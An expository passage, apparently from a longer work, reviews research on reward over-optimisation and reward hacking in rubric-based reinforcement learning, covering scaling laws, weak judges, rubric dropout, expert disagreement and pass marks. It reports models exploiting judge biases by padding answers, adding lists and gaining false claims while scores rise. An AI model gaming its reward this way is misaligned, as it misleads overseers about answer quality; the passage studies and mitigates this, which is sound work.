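Training a model for too long on a judge's score can make its answers worse even as the score rises. This *over-optimisation* is a case of Goodhart's law, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against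 a smaller reward model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

The curves followed simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before optimisation. For *best-of-n*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in true quality is

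$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement runs out. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, quality peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers, and would return to its starting level at $d = 4$, the best of about 24 million. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, with $\beta \log d$ in place of $\beta d$.

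Random errors in the score would not explain the fall. If errors and true quality are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. For quality to fall, the score must contain errors that the model can learn to exploit, such as extra marks for long answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In these terms, *reward hacking* is growth in the bias during training.

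Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers had much the same effect as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, and that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

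### The same curve with rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, looked for this pattern in rubric training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same criteria.

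Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. About a third of the wrongly accepted criteria had two parts, and the answer met only one. For instance, a judge might tick "names the drug and its dose" for an answer that gives no dose.

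Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger judge, it was still rising at the end of training.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), at the same company, found a similar decline with newer models and tried a remedy. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. In medicine, the score from the second judge peaked at around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%. The remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all 16 answers to a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to seem well organised, then no longer raises the score every time. The table gives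 the second judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Subject and method | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half left out | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half left out | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. In medicine, leaving out half the criteria made no difference for the smallest model. Stopping at the peak would have given better results than either method did late in training, if someone could tell when the score had peaked.

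Mahmoud and colleagues offer a test of whether training is still useful that takes little compute. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable it finds those answers with the rubric and with only the question. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks while training is useful. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score didn't reveal that peak, since it kept rising until the end or close to it.

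### What the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge doesn't correct for faults that no criterion covers. In the medical run that used the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

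The likely reason is that the criteria mostly reward including things. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts that a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. As training went on, the answers got longer and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models padding answers to satisfy criteria for completeness.

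The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, and the judges without a rubric are also language models, which may be biased toward short answers. But the result weakens HealthBench as an independent check, because about 76% of the weight in its criteria also rewards including content. A model that has learned to include more will tend to score higher on it. The same concern applies to the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

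### How often experts agree

Asking human experts may not settle such questions, because experts often disagree about open-ended work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation from OpenAI, collected tasks such as legal memos, sales forecasts and nursing notes from 44 occupations. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. One comparison often took them over an hour.

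A grader's verdict $H$ is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the person's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Agreement between human graders was 70.8%. Two graders picking at random among the three verdicts would score 55.6%, because a tie counts as half agreement with either of the other verdicts. Agreement between an automated grader based on GPT-5 and the human graders was 65.7%.

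These figures limit how closely any score can match the experts. If we ignore ties and assume that the same share $p$ of experts favours one side on every task, two experts agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.708 when $p$ is about 0.82. A perfect score would side with the majority each time and match a single expert 82% of the time. But the experts would also agree 70.8% of the time if they were unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on the rest, and then no score could match a single expert more than 70.8% of the time. The average rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether the automated grader is close to the best possible or well short of it.

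Graders still disagree when they mark each criterion separately. In HealthBench, physicians decided only whether an answer met a stated criterion, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that they split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had two graders, so the two agreed about 78% of the time. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and if they had done so at random at that rate, they would have agreed about 65% of the time.

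Differences in how strict the doctors were explain little of this disagreement. Differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. Adding detail to the questions should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though missing information explains only about 3% of the variation. As with the travel experts, nobody judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate noise from lasting differences of opinion.

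*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends mainly on how accurate the scores are among the best answers. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Scores fitted to expert judgments are therefore likely to be least reliable for the best answers, where accuracy matters most for training.

### Explicit standards or unexplained weights

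Rubrics are useful because people can read and correct them. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted rubric criteria into types and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including material. Nobody can do the same with a reward model's single number. A developer who finds a fault like this can add criteria for accuracy and brevity. A hospital that disagrees with a dose in a rubric can change the dose, and readers with different needs can have different rubrics.

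The reward is still a weighted sum, like the driving rewards. Gunjal and colleagues don't explain why an important criterion should count for 0.7 times as much as an essential one. When they removed the importance labels, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels gave no measurable benefit. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, but that is also a choice of weights. A writer who splits "names the drug and its dose" into two criteria doubles its weight without meaning to. Letting the judge give one overall mark avoids the formula, but then nobody can see how the judge weighs the criteria.

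Reading the criteria is also difficult. The medical set alone has about 155,000, written by a model, and even the published examples contain mistakes. One science question is about "immulcifiers", presumably emulsifiers, and its rubric gives marks for explaining them under the wrong name. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Since the formula rewards an answer for meeting each criterion, a judge that applied this one literally would reward answers that leave the risks out.

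So far, the evidence supports using rubrics to find faults in an answer or in the standard itself. It gives much less support to the weights, or to the idea that an answer marked 0.9 is better than one marked 0.8.

### Training to a pass mark

A developer could avoid relying on such small differences by setting a pass mark, an aspiration level for written work. The reward would be 1 for any answer at or above the mark and 0 for the rest, as it already is for a mathematics problem. The training method used in *Rubrics as Rewards* calculates how far each answer's reward is above or below the average for its group of 16. If all 16 answers pass, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing further from that question. The same happens if all 16 fail, so the developer might have to start with a low mark and raise it.

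*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested something close to this, a ceiling on the reward model's score. Lower ceilings substantially reduced reward hacking, and the trained model's answers won more comparisons even though their reward-model scores were lower. The researchers also recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. These results support limiting the score, but the ceiling isn't quite a pass mark, because higher scores still count for more below it and because the researchers compared several ceilings instead of asking readers what was good enough.

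A single pass mark on the total would not fix the headache example, since both answers score 0.66 and would pass or fail together. The developer would need to require the essential criterion separately, just as Simon's job seeker requires a minimum salary whatever the climate. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on the essential criteria alone, and it scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the full rubrics. But it was still trained to maximise the share of criteria it met, and HealthBench gives credit for extra material that the model's training did not reward.

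A pass mark also doesn't correct errors in GPT-4o-mini's judging, so an answer that passes by exploiting those errors earns the same reward as one that deserves to pass. To test the pass mark directly, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same judge, one to get the highest mark it can and the other only to pass, and have experts compare their answers without seeing the rubric.
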